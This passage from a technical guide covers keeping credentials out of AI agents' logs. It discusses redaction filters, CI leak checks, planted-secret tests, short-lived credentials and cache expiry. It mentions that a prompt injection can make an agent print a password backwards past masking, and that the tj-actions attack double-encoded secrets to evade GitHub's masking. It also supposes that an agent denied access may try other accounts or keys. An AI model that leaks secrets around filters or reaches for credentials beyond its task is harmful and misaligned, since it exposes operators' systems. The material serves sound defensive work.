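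The filter also has to run before the first write to disk. CloudBees acknowledges that its build machines write command output to a temporary file and that its product masks secrets only while forwarding the output to the controller or to outside log storage. Until then, any secret in the output stays in plain text on the build machine, where other jobs may be able to read it.

An attacker can get past both filters. CloudBees calls masking a "best-effort defense against accidental disclosure" and says that a malicious author can trivially bypass it. An attacker could do the same by injecting an instruction that makes the agent print the password backwards.

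### When masking hides the fault

De Bourcy and colleagues warn that too much redaction can remove context that people need for review or auditing. This is a risk when a team responds to a leak by lowering every threshold. Suppose the web service comes back on hosts 1 to 15 but keeps crashing on the rest, because the two groups run different versions. An engineer would normally see this from the commit hashes in the log, but not if an entropy filter has masked them all. The 41-character rule causes a similar problem with container images, which systems often identify by a 64-character SHA-256 hash.

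Exact replacement can hide too much when a secret is short or an ordinary word. If someone sets a test password to `backup`, every line about the backup job loses that word, and a careful reader can work out the password from the gaps. GitLab masks only values of at least eight characters, which prevents most of this but leaves shorter passwords visible.

Even a correct mask can make failures harder to diagnose. If svc-ops fails because the agent has an old copy of the password, the old and new values both print as "[redacted]", and the log doesn't show that they differ. A keyed fingerprint, a short code calculated from the password with a separate key, would show the difference without revealing either value. A descriptive mask also helps. CloudBees lets teams include the name of the matching pattern in the replacement text, so an engineer can see whether the mask replaced a cloud key or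 a web token.

Agents add another risk because they act on the masked text. If the agent reads the web service's configuration file through the filter, changes the memory limit and writes the whole file back, it replaces the database password with "[redacted]", and the service can't connect to the database when it restarts. Agents can avoid this by changing single lines instead of rewriting files, and the framework can refuse to save any file in which its mask has replaced a value.

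## Continuous-integration checks that fail when a secret reaches a log

A redaction filter protects only the text that passes through it, and any developer can add a log call that bypasses it. Continuous integration can catch such a call before it is merged into the main code. Some checks trace data through the source code without running it, while others run the program and search its output. An advisory check only warns the developer, while a blocking check prevents the change from being merged until it passes. Blocking checks are harder to ignore, but their false alarms delay work.

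### Tracing a secret through the source code

The Kubernetes project built a blocking check that uses taint analysis, the technique Li and colleagues used on ClawHub's skills. A 2019 audit by the security firm Trail of Bits had found that Kubernetes logged bearer tokens (which admit anyone who holds them) and plain-text secrets for iSCSI, a type of network storage. It also found sensitive data in environment variables. In response, *KEP-1933* (2020), a Kubernetes design proposal, called for an automatic check on every pull request (a proposed change to the code). Kubernetes had other leaks of this kind. *Introduction of datapolicy field tags across all components in KEP-1753*, a message to the project's developers, mentions a security advisory that covered four such vulnerabilities.

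The check ran go-flow-levee, a taint analyser for the Go programming language. It works with four concepts.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where a secret enters the program | A field that holds a storage password, or a call that reads a password from an environment variable |
| Sink | Where a secret must not arrive | Any method of klog, the Kubernetes logging library |
| Propagator | Code that carries data from one value to another | A function that turns an object into text |
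| Sanitizer | Code whose result is safe to log | A function that masks the password |

The analyser reports any path it finds from a source to a sink, unless the path goes through a sanitizer. Kubernetes developers mark the sources by adding a `datapolicy` tag to each field that may hold a credential. Adapted to the 40-host job, the example in Kubernetes' *Verification Tests* would look like this:

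```
type Login struct {
    Host     string
    Account  string
    Password string `datapolicy:"password"`
}

klog.Errorf("login failed: %v", login)         // fails the check
err := connect(login)
klog.Error(err)                                // fails the check
klog.Errorf("login failed on %s", login.Host)  // passes
```

The first log call prints every field, including the password. The second prints an error from a function that had access to the password, so the error might contain it. Database drivers leak connection strings this way. Most errors contain no secret, though, so the rule also raises false alarms.

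The Kubernetes documentation gives developers four ways to fix a failed check, in order of preference: logging only the harmless fields, changing the function to return only a success or failure value that nobody logs, writing and registering a sanitizer, or excluding the function from the analysis. The second option suits agents badly because they have to read the error.

The analysis took about five minutes and ran in parallel with other tests, so developers didn't wait longer for their results. Kubernetes introduced it in stages. In September 2020, developers could trigger it by hand. From December it ran automatically but only warned. It became blocking probably in February 2021 (the proposal says February 2020, but the proposal was written after that date). Before this last stage, the check had to run for one to two weeks without false alarms or other worrying problems.

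Kubernetes had also tried masking tagged fields at runtime. Some developers questioned its performance, and the project decided to remove the feature once the static check was stable.

### What happened to the Kubernetes check

A blocking check can stop all merging when it breaks. In July 2022, Kubernetes developers noticed that their check for secrets in logs was failing every pull request. The analyser crashed on Go 1.19, whose standard library had begun to use a language feature the analyser couldn't handle. The developers moved the job back to Go 1.18 so merging could resume, and an update to the analyser later fixed the crash.

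The check was still in use that October, when Kubernetes (2022) reviewed what had come of the audit, but it has probably stopped running since. An older version of *verify.sh*, the script that runs Kubernetes' standard checks, skipped it by default. A contributor later asked on the proposal's tracking page, Kubernetes' *Defend against logging secrets via static analysis*, whether anything still ran the check. Another replied that it had run in a separate job, which they were now cleaning up. By August 2026, the script that started the analysis was missing from Google's copy of the Kubernetes 1.36 code.

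Developers may see no error when someone removes a check. GitHub and similar services let a team require a check by name, so that a missing result blocks the merge as a failure would.

### What false alarms cost reviewers

A blocking check was practical for Kubernetes partly because its developers had marked the secret fields by hand. An analyser that has to infer which data is secret is wrong much more often. Li and colleagues confirmed leaks in 22 of their 433 most suspicious skills, a precision of 5.1%. Their sample of the remaining skills suggests that reading everything the analyser flagged would have been about as inefficient. The table assumes that a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm.

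| Alarms read | Number | Real leaks | Alarms per leak | Total time | Time per leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With signs of a credential nearby | 433 | 22 | 20 | 72 hours | 3.3 hours |
| All | 2,511 | about 147 | 17 | 419 hours | 2.8 hours |

Three hours of reading for each leak may well be worthwhile, since replacing the svc-ops password in the backup job and for every engineer could take longer. But a blocking check also delays about 19 harmless changes for each leak it stops. If each of those changes waits two hours for a reviewer, the delays total 38 hours.

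Reviewers will also learn that they can approve every alarm without reading it and be right 95% of the time. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) repeats an older warning that a high rate of false alarms can lead people to stop using a tool. According to the documentation for Google's *go-flow-levee*, missed leaks are the more serious error, but false alarms waste developers' time.

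Li and colleagues scanned a whole registry at once. A team that scans its own code would get most of its alarms on the first day, and could record them as known so that only new ones block a merge. Even so, a check with 5.1% precision should only warn until the team has marked its secret fields and reduced the false alarms.

### Taint analysis and command output

The analyser can follow only data that someone has marked. If a developer adds a field for a new kind of token and forgets the tag, the analyser does not flag the token when it is logged. The trace at host 20 is harder to catch because the framework logs a variable that holds command output, and nothing in its code connects that output with the svc-ops password. The shell combined them while the job was running.

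A team can handle this by marking all command output as a source and the redaction filter as the only sanitizer. The sinks then have to include the logger and the functions that save the transcript and send requests to the model. The build then fails if a developer passes unfiltered command output to any of these sinks.

But the analyser does not check that a sanitizer works. It would accept one that misses the password whenever JSON escaping has changed a character, so the team also has to test the sanitizer on sample text.

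### Planting a fake secret

A planted secret is a unique fake credential that a test gives to a program. If the secret turns up in the program's output, the program has leaked it. Chen and colleagues did this when they put a marker in each skill's mock credentials. For the agent that restarts the web service, a test could look like this:

```
for path in [success, wrong_password, timeout, malformed_reply]:
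    left   = random_letters_and_digits(12)
    right  = random_letters_and_digits(12)
    secret = left + '"/' + right

    host   = fake_host(behaviour=path)
    output = capture(stdout, stderr, log_files, transcript,
                     error_reports, requests_to_model)

    run_agent(host, password=secret, log_level=TRACE,
              model=scripted_commands)

    if not host.received(secret):
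        fail(path, "the agent never tried to log in")

    for half in [left, right]:
        for form in [half] + base64_forms(half):
            if form in output:
                fail(path, "secret found in " + output.location(form))
```

Depending on the test case, the fake host accepts the password, rejects it, hangs after receiving it or sends a garbled reply that makes the login library raise an exception. A fixed list of commands replaces the language model, since a live model might behave differently each time. The list should include a login with the shell's trace option on, to repeat what happened at host 20. The test captures requests to the model separately from the logs, because a framework might mask the password in its log but still send it to the provider.

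URL encoding and JSON escaping change the password because it contains a quotation mark and a slash, so a framework that masks only the plain form fails the test. The two halves contain only letters and digits, which neither encoding changes, so a search for the halves finds the password in its plain, URL-encoded and JSON-escaped forms. The search also finds a password that the framework has split between two chunks, because one split can break only one half. Base64 does change the halves, so the test also searches for their Base64 forms.

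The check that the host received the password is easy to forget. Without it, an agent that crashes before logging in would pass.

False alarms are almost impossible because the planted value appears nowhere else. Each half is one of 62¹² possible strings, or about 3.2 × 10²¹. Even a gigabyte of output has only about a billion places where a match could start. The chance that either half appears by accident is therefore about

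2 × 10⁹ / (3.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹³,

which is less than one in a trillion. Searching for the Base64 forms raises this figure, but it remains negligible. A team can safely make such a test blocking, since any failure caused by a match is a real leak. Tests can still fail for other reasons, for example when the fake host doesn't start in time.

The log level matters because many programs print secrets only when set to log more detail. According to GitLab's *CVE-2020-8566* (2020), Kubernetes logged administrator secrets for Ceph, a storage system, only at level 4 or above (higher levels print more). Miggo's *CVE-2020-8564* describes another Kubernetes leak, which needed both that log level and a malformed configuration file. When the program failed to read the file, it put the raw contents in an error message. Only a test that used a malformed file and raised the log level from its default to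 at least 4 could have caught this leak.

### Paths that nobody tests

A planted secret can reveal a leak only on a code path that the test runs. If the framework supports passwords, tokens and private keys, on both hosts with local accounts and hosts that use the directory, the four outcomes above bring the total to 24 combinations. This test covers four of them, so a pass doesn't show whether the other 20 leak secrets.

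Some leaks depend on conditions that few people would think to test. In *Towards Secure Logging*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) present SecLogging, a collection of 101 real security problems in logging code from 63 open-source projects. One comes from Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs. Kafka masked passwords in its settings, but when it didn't recognise a setting, it logged a warning that included the value. An administrator who misspelled the name of a password setting therefore put the password in the log. A planted secret would have exposed this, but only in a test with a misspelled setting name.

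Secrets from other programs need their own test. The test can reproduce the leak through `ps` by starting a dummy process with a second fake credential in its command line and having the agent list the processes. Exact replacement can't mask that credential, so it needs a prefix that a pattern filter can recognise, such as GitHub's `ghp_`.

### Searching the logs that tests already produce

Integration tests, which run several parts of a system together, usually write logs that a CI check can search for sensitive data. Tor Project's *add CI test which searches logs for sensitive data* proposes such a check for Arti, a newer version of Tor's anonymity software. The check would look for as many as possible of the items in the project's safe-logging document. Arti's integration tests already log at a high level of detail, so the check could use their existing output and separate the messages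 by severity afterwards. This would suit a project that allows some data in debugging messages but forbids it in ordinary ones.

The approach takes little work because the tests already exist. It also covers code paths that nobody thought to test for leaks. But like the planted secret, it misses leaks on paths the tests don't run. If the check searches for typical secret formats, it also has the weaknesses of pattern matching and would miss a password like the one for svc-ops.

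Basak and colleagues ran nine secret scanners on source code from 818 repositories with 15,084 known secrets. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, 75%, so a quarter of its reports were wrong. Gitleaks, an open-source scanner, found the largest share of the secrets, 88%, but only 46% of its reports were correct. These results are from 2023, and the tools have changed since. Logs may also be harder to scan than source code, because they contain more commit hashes, request numbers and other harmless random strings. With error rates like these, a nightly report that one engineer reads is more practical than a blocking check.

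A team can avoid most false alarms by planting known credentials in its test environment and searching the logs for those exact values. For example, the agent could restart the web service on three test hosts every night, and a job could search the log platform for the planted passwords each morning. This check would also cover log forwarding and error-monitoring services, which tests on a developer's machine often replace with stand-ins.

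### Asking a language model to review log calls

A language model could in principle review log calls that nobody has tagged or tested. Yuan and colleagues tried this on SecLogging with eight models: GPT-4.1-nano, Llama 3.3, three Qwen models (Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B) and three DeepSeek models (V3, R1 and a smaller, 32-billion-parameter R1). Each model read the faulty code and had to identify the problem's category. In some runs, it also received an explanation of the known patterns, the description from the original bug report, or both.

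Average accuracy ranged from 12.9% for the small DeepSeek model given only the code to 52.5% for DeepSeek-V3 given the bug report's description as well. A check on new code has no bug report, and without one the best result was 46.5%, from GPT-4.1-nano given the explanation of patterns.

Apart from one pattern with only a single example, the models did worst on faulty masking, where code tries to hide a secret and fails. SecLogging has seven such cases, including the one from Kafka. No model identified more than one of the seven in any run, and most identified none. Such code may look correct at first because it does contain a mask.

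The low averages may understate how well the models detected leaks, and a build check only has to detect them. A model that noticed a leak but chose the wrong category received no credit, and the categories overlap. A password logged without a mask could count as "sensitive information exposure" or as "improper redaction or masking". Given only the code, GPT-4.1-nano scored 87.2% on the first category and 10.0% on the second, as we would expect if it put nearly every leak in the first.

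SecLogging also includes a repaired version of each piece of code, but Yuan and colleagues scored detection only on the faulty versions, so a model that reported a problem in every sample would not have been penalized. Their results therefore don't show the false alarm rate, which largely determines whether a team can make a check blocking. All eight models were first released in 2024 or the first half of 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

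Repairs went better. DeepSeek-V3 proposed a fix for all 101 problems, and Yuan and colleagues judged 84 of the fixes effective. In one case, a model tried to fix a leak in an error message by adding new configuration options, but left the faulty line unchanged. A team could use a model to draft a fix after another check has found the leak, then have a developer review it.

### When the build log is the leak

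Continuous integration needs credentials to download private code or deploy a finished program, and its logs can leak them. In March 2025, an attacker took control of tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for GitHub Actions that lists the files a change has touched. More than 23,000 repositories used it. The attacker moved its existing version labels to a malicious commit, so projects that relied on those labels ran the attacker's code even if they had used the same version for months.

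That code searched the memory of the machine running the job for values that GitHub's own software had marked as secret, encoded them in Base64 twice and printed them in the build log. GitHub masks exact matches and common encodings, but the second round of Base64 produced text that its masking didn't match. The password `Fjord"7/mast` becomes `RmpvcmQiNy9tYXN0` after one round and `Um1wdmNtUWlOeTl0WVhOMA==` after two. The attacker didn't need to send the secrets anywhere, because anyone can read the build logs of a public repository.

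None of the checks above would have prevented this. Taint analysis of a team's own code doesn't cover an add-on that the build service downloads, and a planted-secret test examines only the agent's output. A scanner that repeatedly decoded the log could have found the secrets, but only after the log was public, when the team would already have had to revoke them. Projects that identified the add-on by the full hash of an older commit were safe, because an attacker can move a version label but can't change a commit's contents without changing its hash.

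A scanner can cause the same kind of leak itself. Its report goes into the build log, so if it prints a secret it has found, it publishes a value that may previously have been in only one obscure file. GitGuardian's scanner, ggshield, hides the values by default, and Basak and colleagues had to add an option to see them. They left two other scanners out of their comparison because those tools don't report secrets in plain text, though hiding them is the right behaviour for a build server.

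A test that checks for leaked secrets can leak them itself, because many test libraries explain a failure by printing the values they compared. If a test asserts that the output doesn't contain the password, it may print both when it fails. This does no harm with a fake secret planted for the test. With a real credential, the check should report only the file, the line, the name of the matching pattern and perhaps a keyed fingerprint, which is enough for an engineer to find the leak and work out which credential to replace.

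## How long a credential should live

Filters and build checks miss some secrets, and the harm a missed secret can do depends partly on how long it keeps working. Many leaked secrets work for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. At that pace, half of the remaining secrets would still work roughly eight years later.

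The sample can't include many short-lived credentials, since most would have expired before the first test. It shows how slowly people revoke (invalidate) leaked secrets that don't expire on their own. A secret with a short time to live (TTL) expires without anyone having to revoke it.

### How much time a thief gets

If a credential works for a time T after issue and leaks at a random moment in that period, it has T/2 left on average. The 40-host job takes 20 minutes, and the password leaks at host 20, about ten minutes in. A credential that expired with the job would then have about ten minutes left, which is close to the average.

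A thief also needs time to find the secret. If that happens at time d after issue, the usable share of the credential's lifetime is

max(0, 1 − d/T).

If someone finds a credential in the log platform 24 hours after it was issued, a one-hour credential will have expired, but a 90-day key will still have 89 days left.

| Lifetime | Average time left after a random leak | Usable share if found after 1 minute | Usable share if found after 24 hours |
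|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 98.3% | 0% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 99.999% | 98.9% |

GitGuardian calculates that replacing a 90-day key with a 15-minute token cuts the maximum exposure by a factor of 8,640. The harm doesn't fall by the same factor, because a fast attacker could still use most of the token's 15 minutes. GitGuardian also mentions attackers who moved from their first foothold to other systems in under a minute. Short lifetimes protect much better against people who find credentials in old logs and transcripts.

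### From issue to expiry

The svc-ops password has no expiry time, and moving it into a secret store doesn't add one. For short-lived credentials, a team needs an issuer that creates a new credential for each job.

Vault, a secret store made by HashiCorp, can do this for databases. Suppose the agent has to check the web service's database after the restarts. HashiCorp's *Database secrets engine* describes the following steps:

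1. An administrator gives Vault a database account that can create and delete other accounts. The administrator also defines a role, which contains the commands for creating a login, a TTL and a maximum TTL. HashiCorp's example sets these to one hour and 24 hours.
2. The agent's framework proves its identity to Vault, receives a Vault token and uses it to request a login for that role.
3. Vault creates a database user with a unique name and a random password. It returns both with a lease, a record of how long the login will last.
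4. The framework can renew the lease before it expires.
5. When the lease expires, Vault removes the user from the database.

A renewed lease runs from the time of the request, not from the end of the current lease, according to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*. If the framework asks for an hour when the lease is 40 minutes old, the login expires 100 minutes after it was issued. The framework can also ask for less time than it has left, for example five minutes when the job is nearly done. Vault may ignore the requested period, so the framework has to check the reply for the new expiry time.

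Renewing a lease keeps the same password, so a thief's copy stays valid too. If the framework renews throughout the day, T in the calculations above is 24 hours instead of one. Requesting a new login each time avoids this.

Administrators can also end up with a long TTL by not setting one. HashiCorp's *Database Secrets Engine (API)* states that a role without its own TTL takes the system or engine default. HashiCorp's guide to token management lists the system default as 768 hours, or 32 days.

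Amazon Web Services (AWS) issues temporary credentials when a program takes on a role, which in AWS is an identity with a set of permissions. The program receives a key ID, a secret key and a session token. With *AssumeRole*, the default lifetime is one hour and the minimum is 15 minutes. The role's administrator sets the maximum, between one and twelve hours. If a program uses one role to take on another, which AWS calls role chaining, the maximum is one hour. AWS doesn't extend these credentials, so the program requests a new set, and any stolen copy of the old set expires on schedule.

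SPIFFE is a standard for giving programs identities without passwords, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A helper program on each host proves the host's identity to the SPIRE server, for instance with a document from the cloud provider. The helper then checks the properties of each program that asks for an identity, such as the user account it runs under. If they match an entry on the server, the program receives a certificate. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives a default lifetime of one hour for certificates and five minutes for signed text tokens known as JWTs, which also serve as identities. Administrators can change both lifetimes for each entry. By default, the helper replaces a certificate halfway through its lifetime, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*.

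A continuous-integration job can access AWS without a stored key. The build service gives the job a signed token that identifies it, and the job sends the token to AWS. AWS checks the token's signature and expiry time, compares it with the role's rules and returns temporary credentials. The token is called federated because AWS accepts an identity that another organisation has vouched for. The credentials last one hour by default, and a role's maximum, *maxSessionDuration*, can be set from one to twelve hours. The token expires separately, so a job that needs more credentials after the token has expired must first get another one from the build service.

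| Credential | Default lifetime | Permitted lifetime | Early revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault database login | 32 days if nobody sets a TTL | Up to the role's maximum, 24 hours in HashiCorp's example | Yes, Vault removes the login |
| AWS temporary credentials, including those for a build job | 1 hour | 15 minutes to 12 hours, or 1 hour at most with role chaining | No, but an administrator can deny their permissions |
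| SPIRE certificate | 1 hour | Set for each entry | Only where the receiving program checks revocation lists |
| SPIRE JWT | 5 minutes | Set for each entry | Not for a single token |

On-demand credentials don't remove every long-lived secret. Vault keeps the database account it uses to create the temporary ones, and HashiCorp recommends changing that account's password straight after setup so that only Vault knows it. Lynch and Panchal's *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets* describes an agent that exchanges a user's token for a Vault token and then for a database login. The design is meant to remove static credentials, but in the sample request the agent still proves its own identity to Microsoft's login service with an application password. A team that copies the example has to protect and replace that password as carefully as the one for svc-ops.

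### Ending a credential early

Whether anyone can revoke a credential depends on who checks it. A program sends an ordinary Vault token to Vault with every request, and Vault looks it up, so the next request fails once an administrator revokes the token.

A self-contained token, such as a JWT, includes its expiry time and the issuer's signature. The receiving system can check both without contacting the issuer, so it can accept the token even when the issuer is down. But it will also keep accepting a token that the issuer has revoked until that token expires. SPIRL, a vendor of workload identity software, warns that its JWTs stay valid for their full lifetime even after an administrator has marked the signing keys as tainted. That lifetime is 24 hours by default, compared with five minutes in SPIRE.

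Certificates are also self-contained, although an issuer can publish a list of the ones it has revoked. Teleport's *Workload Identity Revocations* notes that these lists work only with programs that support them. Many issuers of short-lived certificates don't publish one. An internet standard, *No Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates* (2024), explains that such a certificate expires before anyone could detect a problem, report it and distribute the news.

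With a Vault database login, the database checks the password, so Vault has to connect to the database and remove the user to revoke the login. That can fail, for instance if the database is unreachable. Since version 1.8, Vault has marked a lease as irrevocable after six failed attempts to revoke it, according to HashiCorp's *Expiration Manager*. The login may then keep working after its TTL. Some of Vault's database plugins let an administrator include the expiry time in the command that creates the login. A database that enforces this time will refuse the login after that time, even if Vault can't remove the user.

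AWS combines the two approaches. Its *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that temporary credentials "cannot be revoked" before they expire, but AWS evaluates their permissions at each request. An administrator can therefore deny every request made with the credentials while they remain valid. The usual policy denies any request made with temporary credentials issued before a chosen time. It doesn't affect requests signed with a user's long-term keys.

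AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that this policy applies to everyone using the role, so if 30 agents share one role, cutting off one of them interrupts the other 29. The policy also doesn't apply to credentials issued later, so the administrator must also remove the agent's permission to assume the role, or the agent can request new credentials. To cut off a single user, AWS recommends denying access by an identifier specific to that user or session, which works best if each task has its own identifier.

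Denying access to a credential also takes time. A contributor to *temp credentials still valid despite deleted the s3 access grant*, a thread on AWS's question forum, says that a new policy can take a few minutes to reach every region. A 15-minute credential that leaks at a random moment has 7.5 minutes left on average, so most of that time may pass before the policy takes effect.

### What short lifetimes cost

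Shorter lifetimes mean more requests to the issuer and less time to repair it when it fails. Suppose 1,000 agents hold credentials with a 15-minute TTL and renew them after two-thirds of that time. Each agent then sends a request every ten minutes, or 600 seconds, and the issuer receives

1,000 / 600 ≈ 1.7 requests a second.

If the issuer goes down, an agent that was about to renew has 15 − 10 = 5 minutes left on its credential, and one that has just renewed has 15. All the agents can therefore work for the first five minutes. After that, about 100 agents lose access every minute until they are all locked out.

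If N agents each renew their credentials after a fraction f of the TTL, T, the credential issuer receives an average of N/(fT) renewal requests per unit of time, and every agent can keep working through an issuer outage of up to (1 − f)T.

| TTL | Renewal after | Requests a second from 1,000 agents | Outage that all agents survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Two-thirds | 1.7 | 5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | Half | 2.2 | 7.5 minutes |
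| 1 hour | Half | 0.6 | 30 minutes |
| 12 hours | Half | 0.05 | 6 hours |

Renewing credentials often adds little load. By default, SPIRE's server accepts up to 500 certificate requests a second from a single network address. Outages are the bigger problem, and the way agents retry can make them worse. After a failed connection, SPIRE's helper waits five seconds before trying again and multiplies the wait by 1.5 after each further failure. Ignoring the small random variation that SPIRE adds, it would try about four minutes into an outage and then not again until after six. An agent whose credential had five minutes left when the outage began could therefore lose access even if the server came back after four and a half. SPIFFE's documentation shows how to cap the wait, for example at 30 seconds.

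A team can also make certificates last longer so that they stay valid during an outage. SPIRE has a setting for this, but the shortest outage it can target is 24 hours, and the certificate has to last at least 12 hours longer than the target. Even with the shortest certificate this allows, a thief could use a stolen one for up to 36 hours.

Issuing a separate credential for every host adds load. If each of the 1,000 agents needs one every 30 seconds, the issuer receives 33 requests a second. When the credential is a database login, each request also creates a new user in the database. Lynch and Panchal list additional database connections and dependence on Vault among the drawbacks of on-demand logins. For very large numbers of programs, Vault offers a lighter token that reduces the load on its storage, but HashiCorp's *Introduction to tokens* shows that nobody can renew these tokens or revoke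 them individually.

GitGuardian suggests credential lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for agents that work with a user in an active session and 15 to 60 minutes for routine background work. It bases these ranges on general practice and offers no measurements. A 30-minute credential would cover the 40-host restart and leave ten minutes for slow hosts.

### Damage within the lifetime

A short TTL does little to limit damage the agent does during its task, because the credential has to be valid then. The agent restarts a host in half a minute, so 15 minutes is long enough to disrupt 30 hosts, and it could delete a database in seconds.

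Narrow permissions help more. When a program takes on an AWS role, it can send a session policy with the request, and the credentials then allow only what both the role and the policy permit. If the role allows restarting and deleting any server, but the session policy allows only restarting the 40 hosts, the agent can restart those hosts but can't delete anything. The framework has to make the request, because a model that could make it from the shell could also leave out the policy.

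The framework could go further and request credentials for one host at a time. An attacker who took control through an injected instruction at host 27 would then have credentials only for that host, provided the agent couldn't request others by itself. But permission to restart a host allows harmful restarts as well as sensible ones. An agent allowed to restart all 40 hosts can restart them all at once and take the service down, so a separate control has to limit simultaneous restarts.

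Revoking a credential when the task ends shortens the time a thief could use it. A one-hour credential for a 20-minute job would otherwise work for another 40 minutes after the job is done. With Vault, the framework can revoke its own token when the job ends, and Vault then revokes every lease created with that token. Spring's *Lease lifecycle management (renewal and revocation)* describes a library for Java programs that does this by default when a program shuts down. If the framework crashes before revoking anything, the TTL still limits how long the credential works.

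On AWS, the framework can request a credential lifetime close to the length of the job, but the minimum is 15 minutes, so a credential for a five-minute task stays valid for ten minutes after the task ends. The patent *Invalidating AWS temporary role assumption access credentials* describes a system that uses session policies and tags to invalidate a user's credentials as soon as the user has finished.

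A short TTL does limit misuse in one way, because the agent has to return to the issuer regularly for new credentials. If an engineer notices an agent misbehaving and disables it at the issuer, its self-contained credentials expire within one TTL. That could stop an agent that has been making bad changes all afternoon, but it is too slow for one that is deleting a database. In that case, the engineer would have to stop the agent itself.

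### Tasks that outlast their credential

If the agent had to restart 200 hosts instead of 40, the job would take 100 minutes, and a one-hour credential would expire after host 120. Spacelift's *Managing AWS credentials for long-running jobs* describes this problem on its infrastructure automation platform. When Spacelift's service takes on the customer's role from another role, the one-hour limit on role chaining applies. For longer jobs, Spacelift recommends that the machine running the job take on the role directly, so that the credential can last up to 12 hours.

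That fixes the error, but it gives a thief up to 12 times as long to use stolen credentials. If the tool can switch credentials mid-run, the framework can instead fetch a new one-hour set whenever the old one is about to expire. It should renew them before a failed login reaches the model, since a model that receives "access denied" at host 121 may try other accounts or keys.

With Vault, the framework has to renew both a credential's lease and the Vault token that created the lease. In *Why is my role's max TTL configuration being ignored?*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a user's database login had a 30-day lease but disappeared after an hour. The reply explained that a lease can't outlive the token that created it. Both also have maximum lifetimes. In HashiCorp's example, a program can renew a 30-minute token repeatedly for 24 hours, after which it has to log in again.

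An agent may need a person's help to log in again. Lynch and Panchal's sample user token is valid for 5,075 seconds, about 85 minutes. If the agent started the 200-host job with that token and had to log in to Vault again after 90 minutes, it would need a new token from the engineer, who might have gone home.

GitGuardian recommends splitting long jobs into stages, each with its own narrow credential. It considers a lifetime of one to six hours reasonable for some stages but says that splitting the job improves security more than the exact lifetime does. The 200 hosts could form 20 batches of ten, each taking five minutes and using a credential that works only on its ten hosts. Before starting a batch, the framework would check that the credential has more than five minutes left.

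Without that check, a credential could expire partway through a step. GitGuardian warns that a failed renewal in the middle of a job can cause partial writes and repeated actions. On host 121, the agent might stop the web service and then be unable to log in to restart it. If the framework records each step as it finishes, the next run can start the service on host 121 and continue from there without repeating the first 120 restarts.

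## Where the agent holds a credential, and for how long

The agent's framework sets how long the agent keeps its own copy of a credential, and this cache lifetime can be shorter or longer than the credential's TTL. In some newer designs, the agent never receives a copy.

### Why agents keep copies

The agent logs in to hosts 16 to 40 as svc-ops, one host every half minute. Without a cache, the framework requests the password from the secret store 25 times. With a cache lifetime of five minutes, it makes three requests, at hosts 16, 26 and 36. For 1,000 agents working at this pace, the load on the store falls from 33 requests a second to 3.3.

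A cache also helps agents keep working through short outages. If the store goes down for one minute at a random moment, about one agent in five will have its five-minute copy of the password expire during that minute, and the others will be unaffected. Without a cache, all of them would fail, because each needs the password every 30 seconds.

The cache lifetime doesn't change how long the credential works. The svc-ops password never expires, but if the framework deletes its copy after five minutes, someone who gets into the framework's memory an hour later won't find it there. The copy that leaked into the transcript at host 20 will still work, though, until someone changes the password. If the framework instead caches a 15-minute credential for a day, it will present an expired credential for most of that day.

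### Defaults in familiar tools

Administrators already use several credential caches, and their defaults differ widely.

| Tool | What it keeps | Default lifetime | Does use extend it? | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sudo, which runs commands with another user's privileges | The time of the last authorised use | 5 minutes | Yes | None |
| ssh-agent, which holds keys for remote logins | Private keys | Forever | No | Only if the user sets one |
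| gpg-agent, which manages encryption and signing keys | Passphrases | 10 minutes, or 30 for SSH keys | Yes | 2 hours |
| git's credential cache, for code repositories | Usernames and passwords | 15 minutes | Yes, in practice | None |

Packagers sometimes change these values. Sudo's manual in Debian 11, for example, gives 15 minutes instead of five.

Sudo stores a timestamp instead of a password, so a thief who copies the file can't use it to log in elsewhere. But the timestamp lets later sudo commands from the same terminal run without a password. If an engineer uses sudo and then starts an agent whose commands share that terminal, the agent may be able to act as administrator too. Sudo (2022) notes that many sites turn this caching off because they consider even five minutes a risk.

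The program ssh-agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, holds keys in memory. OpenSSH's *ssh-agent* documents a `-t` option that sets a maximum lifetime for those keys. A user can also start another program through ssh-agent, and ssh-agent then exits when that program ends. This suits an AI agent's job well, because the keys disappear from memory when the job ends, even if nobody has set a lifetime.

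### Sliding and fixed expiry

Under a sliding expiry, each use restarts the clock. If the period is S, the entry expires at

last use + S.

An agent that logs in every 30 seconds never lets a five-minute sliding period expire, because each login restarts it. Similarly, an agent that checks a repository every ten minutes could keep the password in a 15-minute cache for months.

A fixed expiry counts from the moment the framework stored the copy, so use can't extend it. GnuPG's *gpg-agent* combines the two methods. With its default settings, an ordinary passphrase expires at

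min(last use + 10 minutes, time stored + 2 hours).

It can be hard to tell whether a cache's timeout is fixed or restarts with use. A user wrote to the Git mailing list after setting a 12-hour timeout, leaving work at 5 p.m. and finding that the credentials still worked at 9 a.m. According to the reply, the cache sets a fixed expiry when it stores a password, and reading the password doesn't change it. But git stores the password again whenever a server accepts it, even if it came from the cache, so each successful login restarts the timeout.

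One proposed remedy was to leave the expiry unchanged when git stores the same password again. The Git mailing list's *git-credential-cache inner workings* points out that this fails if the entry expires during a login, because git stores the password afterwards and the cache treats it as new. An agent's framework can avoid the problem by allowing cache writes only from the code that fetches credentials from the secret store.

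Even with a fixed expiry, the svc-ops password is in memory for most of a long job, because the framework keeps refetching it. But the secret store can refuse any of these fetches, for instance if an administrator has disabled the agent.

### Rules for an agent's cache

The rules below use a cache lifetime of five minutes and a safety margin of one minute. For a static password, `ttl_end` is never.

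```
get(system, account, task):
    entry = cache[system, account, task]
    if entry exists and now < entry.expires:
        return entry.secret

    secret, ttl_end = secret_store.fetch(system, account)
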